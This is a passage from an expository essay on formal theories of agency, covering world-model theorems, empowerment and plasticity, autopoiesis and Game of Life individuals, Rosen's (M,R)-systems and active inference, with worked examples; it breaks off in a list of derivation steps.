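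The guarantee has to hold for every goal the method uses. This is a demanding condition, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet it, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee that the probabilities recovered from them would be accurate. The probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more so as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

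The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions for agents with δ below one half. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, its choices must still reveal the probabilities of moving between states. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. After choosing a goal with its first action, the agent can act at random and may succeed without noticing, so it only has to know which goal is more likely to be met. How much an agent has to know therefore depends heavily on how the goals are written. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

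### Two claims about models

These results are compatible with the view of Virgo and colleagues that a model belongs partly to the observer. Virgo and colleagues assume success at one task and show that at least one interpretation exists, whereas the world-model theorems assume success at many tasks in the real environment and show that the agent's choices contain information about that environment. Virgo and colleagues' result applies to a doorstop because it succeeds at its one task, but the world-model theorems do not, because it has no other choices to examine.

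Richens and colleagues draw a similar contrast with Savage's theorem. An observer may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function to a policy that acts at random, but the fit doesn't show that the system has learned anything about the world. But if the system reliably achieves long goals, the probabilities recovered from its choices must be close to the true ones. They also show that if the agent's success is judged by its own model instead of the real environment, the same method recovers that model, whether or not the model is true.

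To apply these theorems, an observer still has to draw the boundary, list the states and actions, and decide which input stands for which goal. Moving the boundary can change what counts as a state, and so which probabilities there are to recover. But once the observer has made these choices, the recovered probabilities are either right or wrong. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses its model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense.

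Both theorems begin with a policy that somebody has already attributed to an agent, so neither can test whether a system is an agent. They help explain how the homeostat can adapt to so many changes without a model of its surroundings. The homeostat is allowed to fail repeatedly while it searches for a new setting, whereas Richens and Everitt's agent has to choose well as soon as it learns what has changed.

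## Can agency be measured as control, without any goal?

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's empowerment measures only how much a system could affect what it later senses, so it needs neither a regulator's target nor a reward maximiser's reward. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is useful to have options before knowing which will matter.

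### The formula

If the world is in state r, a system's empowerment is

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

- A is the system's action, or a sequence of n actions.
- S is what the system's sensors register afterwards.
- I(A; S | r) is the mutual information between the two when the world starts in state r.
- p(a) is a way of choosing actions at random. The formula uses whichever p(a) gives the most mutual information, so the result depends on what the system could do and not on what it usually does.

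Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. For a noisy telephone line, it is the most information the line can carry. Here the channel runs from the system's actions, through its surroundings, to its sensors.

Mutual information alone cannot show which variable controls the other, so empowerment uses the probabilities of S when somebody sets A from outside. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, so the needle has no empowerment over the weather.

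When every action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is log₂ of the number of outcomes that the sensors can tell apart. A robot on an open grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. These five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put. That leaves three outcomes, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

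Noise reduces empowerment. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse on an icy floor slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it chooses each side half the time, it also ends up on each side half the time, so its final position has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing its choice still leaves 0.81 bits, because it may have slipped, so its empowerment is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. Other ways of choosing give less. Choosing the right-hand side nine times in ten gives 0.07 bits, and always choosing it gives none.

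In less symmetrical cases, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find the best p(a). It starts with equal probabilities, raises the probabilities of the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome, and repeats this step until the result settles.

With longer sequences of actions, empowerment depends on more of the surroundings. On the open grid, the 25 possible sequences of two moves reach only 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a 10-by-10 maze in which five-move empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares). Squares with high empowerment also tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covered only five moves. This can't be true of every world, since the calculation leaves out whatever lies beyond the fifth move.

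### The cheese and the cue

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) use a T-shaped maze in *Active Inference* to show that empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. One arm, chosen at random, contains cheese, and the other gives an electric shock. The agent can go left, right, or down to a cue, an arrow that points to the cheese. Once the agent enters either arm, it cannot leave, so it keeps observing the same thing whatever it does.

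| Situation | What the agent expects from its three moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | left or right: cheese or shock, equally likely; down: an arrow | 1 bit |
| In an arm | the same observation from every move | 0 bits |
| After seeing the cue | one arm: cheese; the other: shock; down: an arrow | 1.58 bits |

At the start, left and right count as one option because the agent expects the same from both. After seeing the arrow, it has three options. The maze is the same, but the agent has new information. Wilson and colleagues describe the three levels as intermediate, low and high agency.

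These figures are for potential empowerment, which assumes the agent is free to choose any action. Wilson and colleagues contrast it with actual empowerment, which counts only the actions the agent's preferences allow. In an example they take from Polani, a footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal she will only shoot. Their cheese-loving agent always goes to the cue and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout. A test of agency based on actual empowerment would therefore give its lowest score to an agent with a clear purpose and a good plan.

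Potential empowerment avoids this problem but depends heavily on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position. Going left and going right then lead to different observations from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about, such as cheese and shock. This would restore their result but also bring goals back into the measure.

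### Empowerment as a drive

So far empowerment has been a property of a situation. It can also be a drive, if a system calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to and goes to the one with the most. The calculation for the robot in the corner assumes random choices, but a robot with this drive would choose to walk out of the corner.

Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. This might link drives as different as those for money, status and sugar. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

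In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) gave the empowerment drive to a simulated flock of 125 agents. Each agent moved at a constant speed and tended to turn towards the average heading of its neighbours, but it could also steer. Its empowerment was how much its steering could influence its own later heading. A heading can take infinitely many values, so empowerment would be infinite with a perfect sensor. The simulation therefore included sensor noise and limited the agents' steering power.

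Without a drive to maximise empowerment, the agents soon all flew the same way, and their average empowerment fell steadily as their neighbours' influence increased. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher and the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions. On a scale where 1 means all headings agree and 0 means they cancel out, the ordinary flock came close to 1 and the one maximising empowerment stayed near 0.

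In another version, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up with one another, and the leader flew the opposite way.

The designers did not program the two streams, but they did choose what the agents sensed. Shah and colleagues compare their flock with a 2019 flock whose agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. Two versions of "keep your options open" can therefore produce nearly opposite behaviour.

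The evidence that such a drive helps with ordinary tasks is mixed. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained programs in small grid worlds that gave a reward only at the end. In a world of three connected rooms, a standard program took an average of 6.7 million steps to master the task. One with a bonus inspired by empowerment took 0.67 million, and one with a bonus for novelty took 0.33 million. In a world with a key and a locked door, the three did not differ significantly. In a third world, the program with the empowerment bonus was slightly faster than the other two. There were only ten runs of each, and the bonus matches empowerment only under several assumptions.

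### What the modeller has to supply

To calculate empowerment, someone has to specify the system's actions, its sensors and how far ahead to look. For example, a thermostat might control the heater in a room that starts at 15 degrees, warms by a degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by a degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat's sensor shows only whether the room is below 20 degrees. Over four minutes the thermostat has no empowerment, because the sensor will read "below 20" whatever the heater does. Over five minutes it has 1 bit, because constant heating just reaches 20. If the sensor showed whole degrees instead, the thermostat could produce six different readings after five minutes, which would give it 2.58 bits.

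Klyubin and colleagues found the same dependence with a robot and a box on a grid. If the robot could push the box and sense where the box was, squares near the box had higher empowerment than others. If it could push the box but not sense it, every square had the same empowerment. If the box was fixed in place, squares near it had lower empowerment because it blocked the way, whether or not the robot could sense it.

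More power or better sensors can make empowerment less useful. In the maze of 100 squares, a robot that looks 100 moves ahead can reach every square from anywhere, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one place to another. Empowerment is also equal everywhere if the robot's sensors record every move it has made, because every sequence of moves then counts as a different outcome. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

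*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment, relative to a time horizon, a level of resolution and an amount of energy use. Measuring empowerment also requires a system that can act. In simulations in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a system that had to keep repairing itself lost most of its empowerment once noise was high and repairs took a lot of resources.

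### Control over the wrong things

Because empowerment leaves out goals, it counts useless control as much as useful control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person wants one of four outcomes and a robot assistant doesn't know which. The robot can connect her controls either to the outcomes or to a board of seven switches unrelated to them. She has three steps.

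If she has the board, she can flip one of the seven switches or none at each of the three steps, so she has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If she has the outcomes, she can bring about one of the four at the first, second or third step, or do nothing, so she has 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the board, even though she could then never get what she wanted.

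A thermostat wired backwards also has the same empowerment as a working one, because the formula includes the switch and the sensor but not the rule that connects them. As a criterion of agency, non-zero empowerment excludes rocks, which have no actions, though a completely paralysed person would also score very low. But it can't distinguish a system that uses its influence from one that merely has it.

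### Being influenced

The missing rule concerns an agent's capacity to be influenced by what it observes, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) calls plasticity. A jammed thermostat has no plasticity, because its readings don't affect its switch.

Comparing the two required a closed-loop version of empowerment, in which later actions can depend on earlier observations. Klyubin and colleagues' version is open-loop, which means that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In the T-maze, an agent that had to fix two moves in advance could only choose between ending with an arrow and ending with an unknown mixture of cheese and shock, which is 1 bit. If it can look at the cue before its second move, it can choose between cheese, shock and an arrow, which is 1.58 bits.

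Philippe Capdepuy proposed measuring closed-loop empowerment with directed information, and both Abel and colleagues and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build on this idea. For actions A₁, A₂, ... and the observations O₁, O₂, ... that follow them, it is

I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, ..., Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, ..., Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the sum measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations alone can predict. Empowerment is the largest value of this sum over a set of possible agents. Plasticity uses the same sum with the roles reversed, so it measures how much the observations help to predict the actions.

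Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. They also prove that the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the total mutual information between actions and observations. This total is limited. A two-position switch can carry at most 10 bits in ten minutes, so the more its movements depend on past readings, the less they can influence later ones.

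*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) shows that an agent can have plasticity without empowerment. It gives an equation for maximising plasticity, similar to the one for maximising reward. In a test world with two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger world, the agent could enter a room where every action led to a random square or one where every move worked as intended. It chose the random room, where each step gave it something unpredictable to respond to. An agent that maximised empowerment would have avoided that room, because its actions there had no effect on which square it reached.

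Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. This would exclude a jammed thermostat, which has no plasticity, and a weather station that only records, which has no empowerment. A working thermostat is harder to classify. Its readings completely determine its switch, so the switch adds no information beyond the readings, and the directed information from its actions is zero. It has empowerment only if the set of possible agents includes thermostats that follow other rules. Without such a set, no system whose observations fully determine its actions would be an agent, however well it pursued its goals.

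If the set is wide enough for the thermostat to pass, the room passes too, because each one's plasticity is the other's empowerment and both measures are above zero. A thermostat wired backwards also passes. Counting the working thermostat as an agent but not the room requires something that neither measure includes, such as a goal that the thermostat can fail to meet.

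## Does an agent have to produce and maintain itself?

A cell dies if it fails to control what crosses its membrane, but a thermostat is unaffected if it fails to keep a room at 20 degrees. Some biologists and philosophers think goals come from this difference, and that only a system that keeps itself in existence can be an agent. They build on autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's theory of what makes something alive, although the two originally denied that living things have goals.

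### A machine that makes itself

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components. The components must continually regenerate the network through their interactions. They must also make the network a distinct thing in the space where they exist, by setting its boundary.

In a cell, the processes are chemical reactions. Some of them make the molecules of the membrane, which would otherwise fall apart, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together to go on reacting. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, describes autopoiesis roughly as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation", meaning that the molecules speed up one another's production and also maintain whatever confines them.

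A car is not autopoietic, because other machines made its parts. Nor is a crystal, because it is defined by how its parts are arranged, not by a process that makes them. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) also exclude ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins. Ribosomes make the proteins in other ribosomes, but they do not carry out all the processes needed to assemble one. The definition does not require reproduction, since something has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce.

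An autopoietic machine regulates its own organisation, the network of relations between its molecules, which stays the same as the molecules are replaced. Maturana denied that living things have inputs and outputs. He compared them to a pilot who lands in darkness by keeping his instrument readings within limits, and is puzzled when his friends congratulate him on the landing. On this view, the sensors and actions that POMDPs and empowerment start from are part of an observer's description of the system.

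### The 1974 simulation

Varela, Maturana and Uribe illustrated the definition with a computer simulation. Particles of substrate fill most of a square grid, and one or more catalysts move among them at random. There are three kinds of reaction:

- Production: a catalyst next to two particles of substrate turns them into one link.
- Bonding: links join into unbranched chains, which may close into a ring.
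- Decay: at each step, every link has the same small probability of turning back into substrate.

Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and free links cannot, and links in a chain do not move. If a ring closes around a catalyst, substrate drifts in, the catalyst turns it into links, and the links are trapped inside. When a link in the ring decays, one of the free links can drift into the gap and bond there. The ring therefore holds in the catalyst and free links needed to repair it.

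Repair is slow because each catalyst makes at most one link per step, and that link has to reach the gap by chance. Varela and colleagues found that nothing viable formed unless a link's probability of decay was below about 0.01 per step. At that rate, a ring of ten links, about the smallest that can enclose any space, loses a link every ten steps on average, and a ring of 50 loses one every two steps. Decay therefore also limits how large a ring can grow.

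For more than twenty years, the standard demonstration of autopoiesis depended on an unpublished rule. McMullin (1997) reviewed the algorithm in order to reimplement it and found significant discrepancies with the published results. McMullin and Varela (1997) then recovered the missing rule from unpublished source code for an early version of the program. The rule stops free links near a chain from bonding with one another. Without it, links inside the ring tend to form short chains that cannot move, which leaves too few free links for repairs. With the rule restored, self-repairing rings appeared and persisted.

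Even with this rule, the ring does not make the catalysts it needs, and those catalysts never decay. Varela and colleagues end with a six-step test for autopoiesis, and the last step allows an exception for permanent components that help to produce the others. Without that exception, the ring would fail the test. The exception seems too generous, because a cell has to make its own enzymes.

### Individuals in the Game of Life

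The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has tried to make the theory exact in a simpler world, the Game of Life, where every cell of a grid is either live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and all others are dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The pattern persists even though it occupies different cells as it moves.

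Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, explains Beer's method and extends it to related worlds. A process consists of a cell, its eight neighbours and whether the cell comes alive, dies or stays as it was. One process enables another if its result is something the other needs at the next step. The processes in a glider enable one another in a closed network, which includes some of the dead cells around the five live ones.

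The block, a two-by-two square of live cells, is a simpler example. Each of its cells has the other three as neighbours, so all four survive. On an otherwise empty grid, the 12 dead cells around them have at most two live neighbours each, so they stay dead. If one of them came alive, at least one cell of the block would have four live neighbours and die. The block therefore depends on the dead cells around it as well as on its live ones.

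According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer finds that both blocks and gliders satisfy Maturana and Varela's conditions. This is surprising for the block, which never changes, because Maturana and Varela excluded crystals partly for being static. Beer can reply that the game's rules determine every cell afresh at each step. It is debatable whether this counts as production, and the glider seems a better example.

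Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, use the glider's organisation to work out when it survives. The same idea can be applied to the block. Let x be a state of the grid, f(x) the state one step later, and V the set of states that contain the block, meaning its four live cells and the 12 dead ones. V then has two parts:

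- The viable part contains every x in V for which f(x) is also in V.
- The destructive part contains every x in V for which f(x) is not in V.

Suppose we put a live cell to the right of the block, level with its top row and separated from it by one empty column. Two dead cells in the gap now have three live neighbours each, so they come alive and turn the block into a rectangle of six cells. One step later, the rectangle becomes a "beehive", a hollow ring of six live cells that never changes again. But if we put a second live cell directly below the first, the two dead cells in the gap have four live neighbours each and stay dead. The two added cells then die, and the block survives. Nobody had to specify which of these changes the block can survive, because that follows from its organisation and the rules of the game.

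Similarly, Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, separates the disturbances that destroy a glider from those it survives, and maps how the survivable ones change it. A glider has 16 forms, four for each of the four directions it can travel in. Its surroundings can affect which form comes next, and Beer and colleagues sort the possible transitions into six classes, treating symmetrical ones as the same. Beer calls this map the glider's cognitive domain. If two surroundings have the same effect on the glider, its later behaviour cannot depend on the difference between them. In this minimal sense, a glider perceives some differences and not others.

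Biehl considers this work a significant step towards a formal definition of agents, but notes that it does not specify in general which structures count as individuals. It also applies only to deterministic worlds and leaves out goals. Anyone applying it must also decide whether a structure survives when it briefly loses its organisation. For example, Gaul illustrates a block that gains two live cells in its boundary and loses them at the next step. Under the strict definition of V above, the block stops existing and then comes back, but a looser definition would count it as surviving throughout.

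The Game of Life also does not model energy or wear. A glider on an empty grid goes on forever without taking anything in, whereas a living cell needs a constant supply of matter and energy.

### Better and worse ways of staying alive

By 2002, Varela had come to think that autopoiesis does give living things purposes. In a paper with Andreas Weber, he argued that an organism's concern for its own continuation gives its surroundings meaning, so that sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium.

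Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argues that self-production alone cannot support this claim because it is all or nothing. Suppose a ring of links needs at least ten links to stay closed. One ring has 40 links but loses two more per minute than it replaces, so it will reach the limit in 15 minutes. Another has 12 links and is growing. The first is in trouble and the second is recovering, but both are equally autopoietic, so a definition that only separates existing from not existing cannot distinguish illness from health.

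Di Paolo's solution is to require adaptivity as well. A system is adaptive if it can tell whether a change is bringing it closer to the limit of its survival or taking it further away, and can reverse a change toward the limit before reaching it. The ring in the 1974 simulation repairs itself but isn't adaptive, because the catalyst follows the same rule whether the ring is intact or about to collapse. Ashby's homeostat changes its rule only after a variable has left its limits. An organism that waited that long would be dead, so it has to respond while the variable is still moving toward the limit.

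Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency builds on this. Their three conditions are:

- Individuality: the system defines its own identity and boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is at least sometimes the active source of changes in how it interacts with its environment.
- Normativity: it regulates this activity in relation to norms of its own.

An agent is then an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that even very simple protocells, chemical systems with some features of living cells, can meet all three conditions. For example, a protocell that makes its own membrane might slowly take in water. If it responds to the rising pressure by spending energy to pump salt out, less water enters and it does not burst. It meets the conditions because it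 made its own boundary, it started the pumping, and the pumping can succeed or fail. The 1974 ring meets at most the first condition, since it does nothing to regulate what passes through it.

The protocell doesn't need a nervous system or the ability to move to count as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues also say their definition is not restricted to living organisms. However, it excludes every machine that depends on someone else to build and repair it.

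### Does a need amount to a norm?

The argument depends on inferring that what a system must do to persist is a norm for that system. In their original theory of autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela rejected this inference. They held that a purpose helps a listener imagine how a machine works but is never part of the machine's organisation, and Maturana wrote that a living system "is not a goal-directed system". *Living systems* compares this autopoietic approach with the enactive approach of writers such as Di Paolo, and finds that they disagree about whether biology needs the language of purpose.

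The best reason to accept the step is that the standard doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Whether a thermostat should keep a room at 20 degrees depends on who is using the room, but a cell whose membrane dissolves stops existing, whatever anyone wanted from it. The need also helps explain why the activity exists, since the protocell has pumps today because earlier pumping kept it going long enough to make more of them. A goal requires a condition that the system can fail to meet and that an observer did not choose, and this seems to provide one.

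But many things have needs without having norms. A candle flame needs oxygen and helps to sustain itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns, but it does not make a mistake when it goes out. Enactive writers can reply that a flame does not produce a boundary or act to prevent its own extinction. The difference is real, because an adaptive system responds differently to changes that help it and changes that harm it. But "help" here means only "make it last longer", and we need another premise to conclude that the system ought to last longer.

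Organisms also pursue goals that shorten their lives. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die, and a salmon that stayed at sea could live longer. Natural selection favors this because salmon that spawn leave offspring. If spawning is a goal of the salmon, the norm comes from the history of its species rather than from what the salmon needs to persist.

Goals could come from design or learning in a similar way. A homing torpedo destroys itself when it reaches its goal, so it fails if success is measured by persistence. Enactivists reply that the goal belongs to the navy that launched it. That is plausible for a torpedo, but less so for Sutton and Barto's chess program, which learns to capture pieces at the expense of winning, which is what its designers wanted.

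An enactivist could still say that the program only behaves as if it had a goal, because nothing is at stake for it. But people have many goals, such as finishing a crossword, that don't affect their survival. If these goals are real because they belong to a being that also maintains itself, then self-maintenance is necessary for having goals but does not determine what they are. It is then unclear why learning could not make goals real in a system that is not alive. Self-maintenance is probably one way for a system to have goals that no observer gave it, but this argument does not show that it is the only way.

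### Can a computer do it?

If agency requires self-production, it matters whether a program could have the right kind of organisation. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that it could not. His models, called (M,R)-systems for metabolism and repair, consist of functions that produce one another. Metabolism, f, turns food, a, into components, b. The machinery of metabolism wears out, so a repair function, Φ, uses the components to make more of it. But Φ also needs replacing, and adding another function to replace it would only raise the same problem again. Rosen avoided an endless series by letting the components themselves act as a function that turns f into Φ:

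f(a) = b, Φ(b) = f, b(f) = Φ

Everything in the system except the food now comes from something else in the system. Rosen argued that no computer program can fully simulate such a system, because each function presupposes the others, while a program has to be built from parts that are already defined. His conclusion may also apply to autopoietic systems, since Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis (2003), in *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems*, find a deep conceptual link between the two kinds of system.

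Computers can handle some circular definitions. The equation x = x/2 + 1 defines x in terms of itself, but a program that starts from 0 and keeps applying the right-hand side gets 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the solution, 2. Programming languages also let functions take other functions as inputs and refer to themselves. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart used such functions to give a computable version of Rosen's closed loop. In *Closing the Loop* (2024), López-Díaz and Gershenson add time to a successor of Rosen's models, within a computational framework meant to capture autopoiesis. The circle can then become a sequence in which existing enzymes make later ones. These replies seem to answer Rosen's argument from circularity.

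An organism has to work out for itself which of the countless features of its surroundings matter. Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued in 2024 that organisms can do this because they produce and maintain themselves, and that no algorithm can do it in general. An algorithm works on a problem that somebody has already specified, with a list of possible inputs and a definition of success, so in their view it would need to be told in advance what might be relevant.

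A critic can reply that a simulation of a cell would need only the laws of chemistry and the positions of the molecules, not a list of what is relevant to the cell. If those laws are computable, the critic argues, the simulated cell should respond to sugar as a real one does. The defender's best answer is that a simulated cell is still not a cell, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. This moves the dispute from what computers can calculate to whether a calculation can be an instance of self-production.

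Maturana and Varela's definition refers to the space in which the components exist, and in 1974 Varela and colleagues said this could be any space, including a grid in a computer. By that standard, their ring of links is itself autopoietic, not just a representation of an autopoietic system. Anyone who insists on physical self-production has to reject this part of the original theory. They can point out that the ring repairs its links but does not maintain the computer it runs on.

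## Does active inference make an agent of everything that persists?

The free energy principle requires less of a system than self-production does. The system only has to keep to its usual states and have a boundary, which can be purely statistical. The principle then describes the system as if it were inferring what lies outside. Cells fit this description, and stones may too. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) attempts "a theory of every 'thing'" that differs statistically from other things.

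Active inference shares the free energy principle's vocabulary but has a different purpose, which is to build artificial agents or model real ones. The modeller specifies how an agent's observations arise and which ones it prefers, then calculates what it will do. Such a model might predict a rat's choices well even if the free energy principle were false. Showing that the principle is true of stones would also not show that they plan anything.

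### A bound on surprise

The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o). The thermostat's sensor reads "cold" in 26% of minutes, so a "cold" reading has a surprise of 1.94 bits. Calculating this directly requires adding up the probability of the reading over every hidden state that could have caused it. That is easy with two hidden states, but not with the many that could cause what an eye sees on a busy street.

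Variational free energy avoids the sum. It depends on a belief q about the hidden state η, which can be any probability distribution, and on a generative model p(η, o), which gives the joint probability of each hidden state and observation:

F = Σ q(η) log₂ (q(η) / p(η, o))

Since p(η, o) = p(η | o) × p(o), this is the same as

F = D(q ‖ p(η | o)) − log₂ p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief q and the posterior that Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and the two are equal only when q matches the posterior. An agent that adjusts q to lower F therefore brings q closer to the posterior without having to know the posterior in advance.

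After a "cold" reading, the joint probabilities are 0.18 for a cold room and 0.08 for a warm one. The table shows the free energy of several beliefs.

| Believed probability that the room is cold | Free energy (bits) | Excess over surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the prior) | 2.69 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.69 (the posterior) | 1.94 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.12 | 0.18 |

Free energy is also the sum of complexity, which is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and inaccuracy, which is how surprising the reading would be if the belief were true. For the posterior, these are 0.82 and 1.13 bits. Changing the belief affects both terms, but an agent can also reduce inaccuracy by acting. If a thermostat's model always assigns a high probability to the room being warm, "cold" readings will have a high free energy until the heater warms the room and the readings change to match the model.

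*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated arm that writes. The program is built to predict that a sequence of points will attract its finger. From this, it computes what the joints would sense and moves them to cancel the difference between the predicted and actual sensations. The result looks like handwriting. One of the program's internal variables responded to downstrokes both when the program was writing and when it was only shown the same movements, much as mirror neurons do in animals.

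### Paying to look

Variational free energy applies to an observation the agent has already made. To compare plans, active inference uses expected free energy, which scores the observations that a plan π would probably produce:

G(π) = D(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) + Σ Q(η | π) H(o | η, π)

Q represents the agent's predictions, and P(o) represents its preferences over observations. The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) instead defines risk using preferences over states of the world.

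In the maze of Wilson and colleagues, for example, one arm holds cheese and the other a shock. Suppose the arrow is right only nine times in ten, and the agent has two moves. It can enter an arm at once and stay there for both moves, or look at the arrow first and then follow it, which gives up one move's worth of cheese. On each move, its preferences assign probability 0.75 to cheese, 0.1 to a left arrow, 0.1 to a right arrow and 0.05 to a shock.

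| Plan | Predicted observations | Risk (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | cheese twice or shock twice, equally likely | 3.74 | 0 | 3.74 |
| Look first | an arrow, then cheese (90%) or a shock (10%) | 2.66 | 0.47 | 3.13 |

For the guess, the preferences give "cheese twice" a probability of 0.75² = 0.5625 and "shock twice" 0.05² = 0.0025. The risk is therefore 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.5625) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.0025) = 3.74 bits. Guessing has no ambiguity, because the position of the cheese completely determines what the agent will observe in the arm. Looking first has some ambiguity, because the arrow could be wrong, but its total of risk and ambiguity is lower, so the agent looks first.

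The same total also equals the expected value of −log₂ P(o), where P(o) is the preference probability of observation o, minus the information the observations provide about the hidden state. Both plans eventually reveal where the cheese is, which is 1 bit of information, so the agent looks first here only because looking makes a shock less likely. In other cases, a difference in information determines which plan the agent chooses. One extra bit lowers the total as much as doubling the preference probability of what the agent observes, even if the agent could never use the information. By contrast, information is useful to an ordinary maximiser of expected utility only if it can improve a later choice.

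Friston and colleagues also simulate an agent that acts only to gain information. The agent has three hypotheses about a picture (an upright, inverted or rotated face) and no preferences about what it sees. It moves its eye to wherever it expects to learn most, avoids the spot it has just left, and becomes more confident over eight eye movements.

Writing preferences as probabilities has some odd consequences. The maze agent's preferences make cheese 15 times as probable as a shock, so a shock is 3.9 bits worse. But a plan certain to produce cheese on a given move still has a risk of 0.42 bits, because the preferences give cheese a probability of only three-quarters. Preferences also resemble predictions. In an example from Friston and colleagues, a fish believes that the water happens to carry it towards food. Its muscles make this true, but it does not know that it is swimming after the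 food.

Wilson and colleagues keep beliefs and desires separate. Their agent's beliefs are its probabilities for hidden states, and its desires are its prior preferences for observations, so it can believe it has no cheese and still want some. This seems a better way to describe an agent, because a fish that confidently expected food whatever it did would have no reason to look for any.

To apply the method, Da Costa and colleagues specify one model for predictions and another for preferences. They then estimate the expected free energy of each possible sequence of actions and assign higher probabilities to sequences with lower expected free energy. A simulated agent takes the most probable next action. A researcher studying real behaviour can use the probabilities to predict how often a person will make each choice.

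### From a steady state to apparent inference

The free energy principle does not start with a designer's model. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, turn around the question of what things must do in order to exist, and ask what they must do if they exist. Their derivation divides the world into four kinds of states:

- Internal states, μ, which belong to the inside of the thing.
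- External states, η, which belong to everything outside it.
- Sensory states, s, which external states can influence directly and internal states cannot.
- Active states, a, which internal states can influence directly and external states cannot.

The sensory and active states form the Markov blanket. Given the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside are statistically independent:

p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) × p(η | s, a)

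In Friston and colleagues' example of a single cell, the sensory states belong to the surface membrane, the active states to the protein filaments beneath it, and the internal states to the rest of the cell.

The argument from here to inference has five steps:

1. The whole system changes according to a fixed rule plus random noise.
2. It settles into a steady state. Individual states keep changing, but the probability of finding the system in each of them does not. To keep these probabilities constant, part of the motion has to run towards more probable, less surprising states, which offsets the noise. Another part can circulate among equally probable ones.
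3. For each sensory state, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states.
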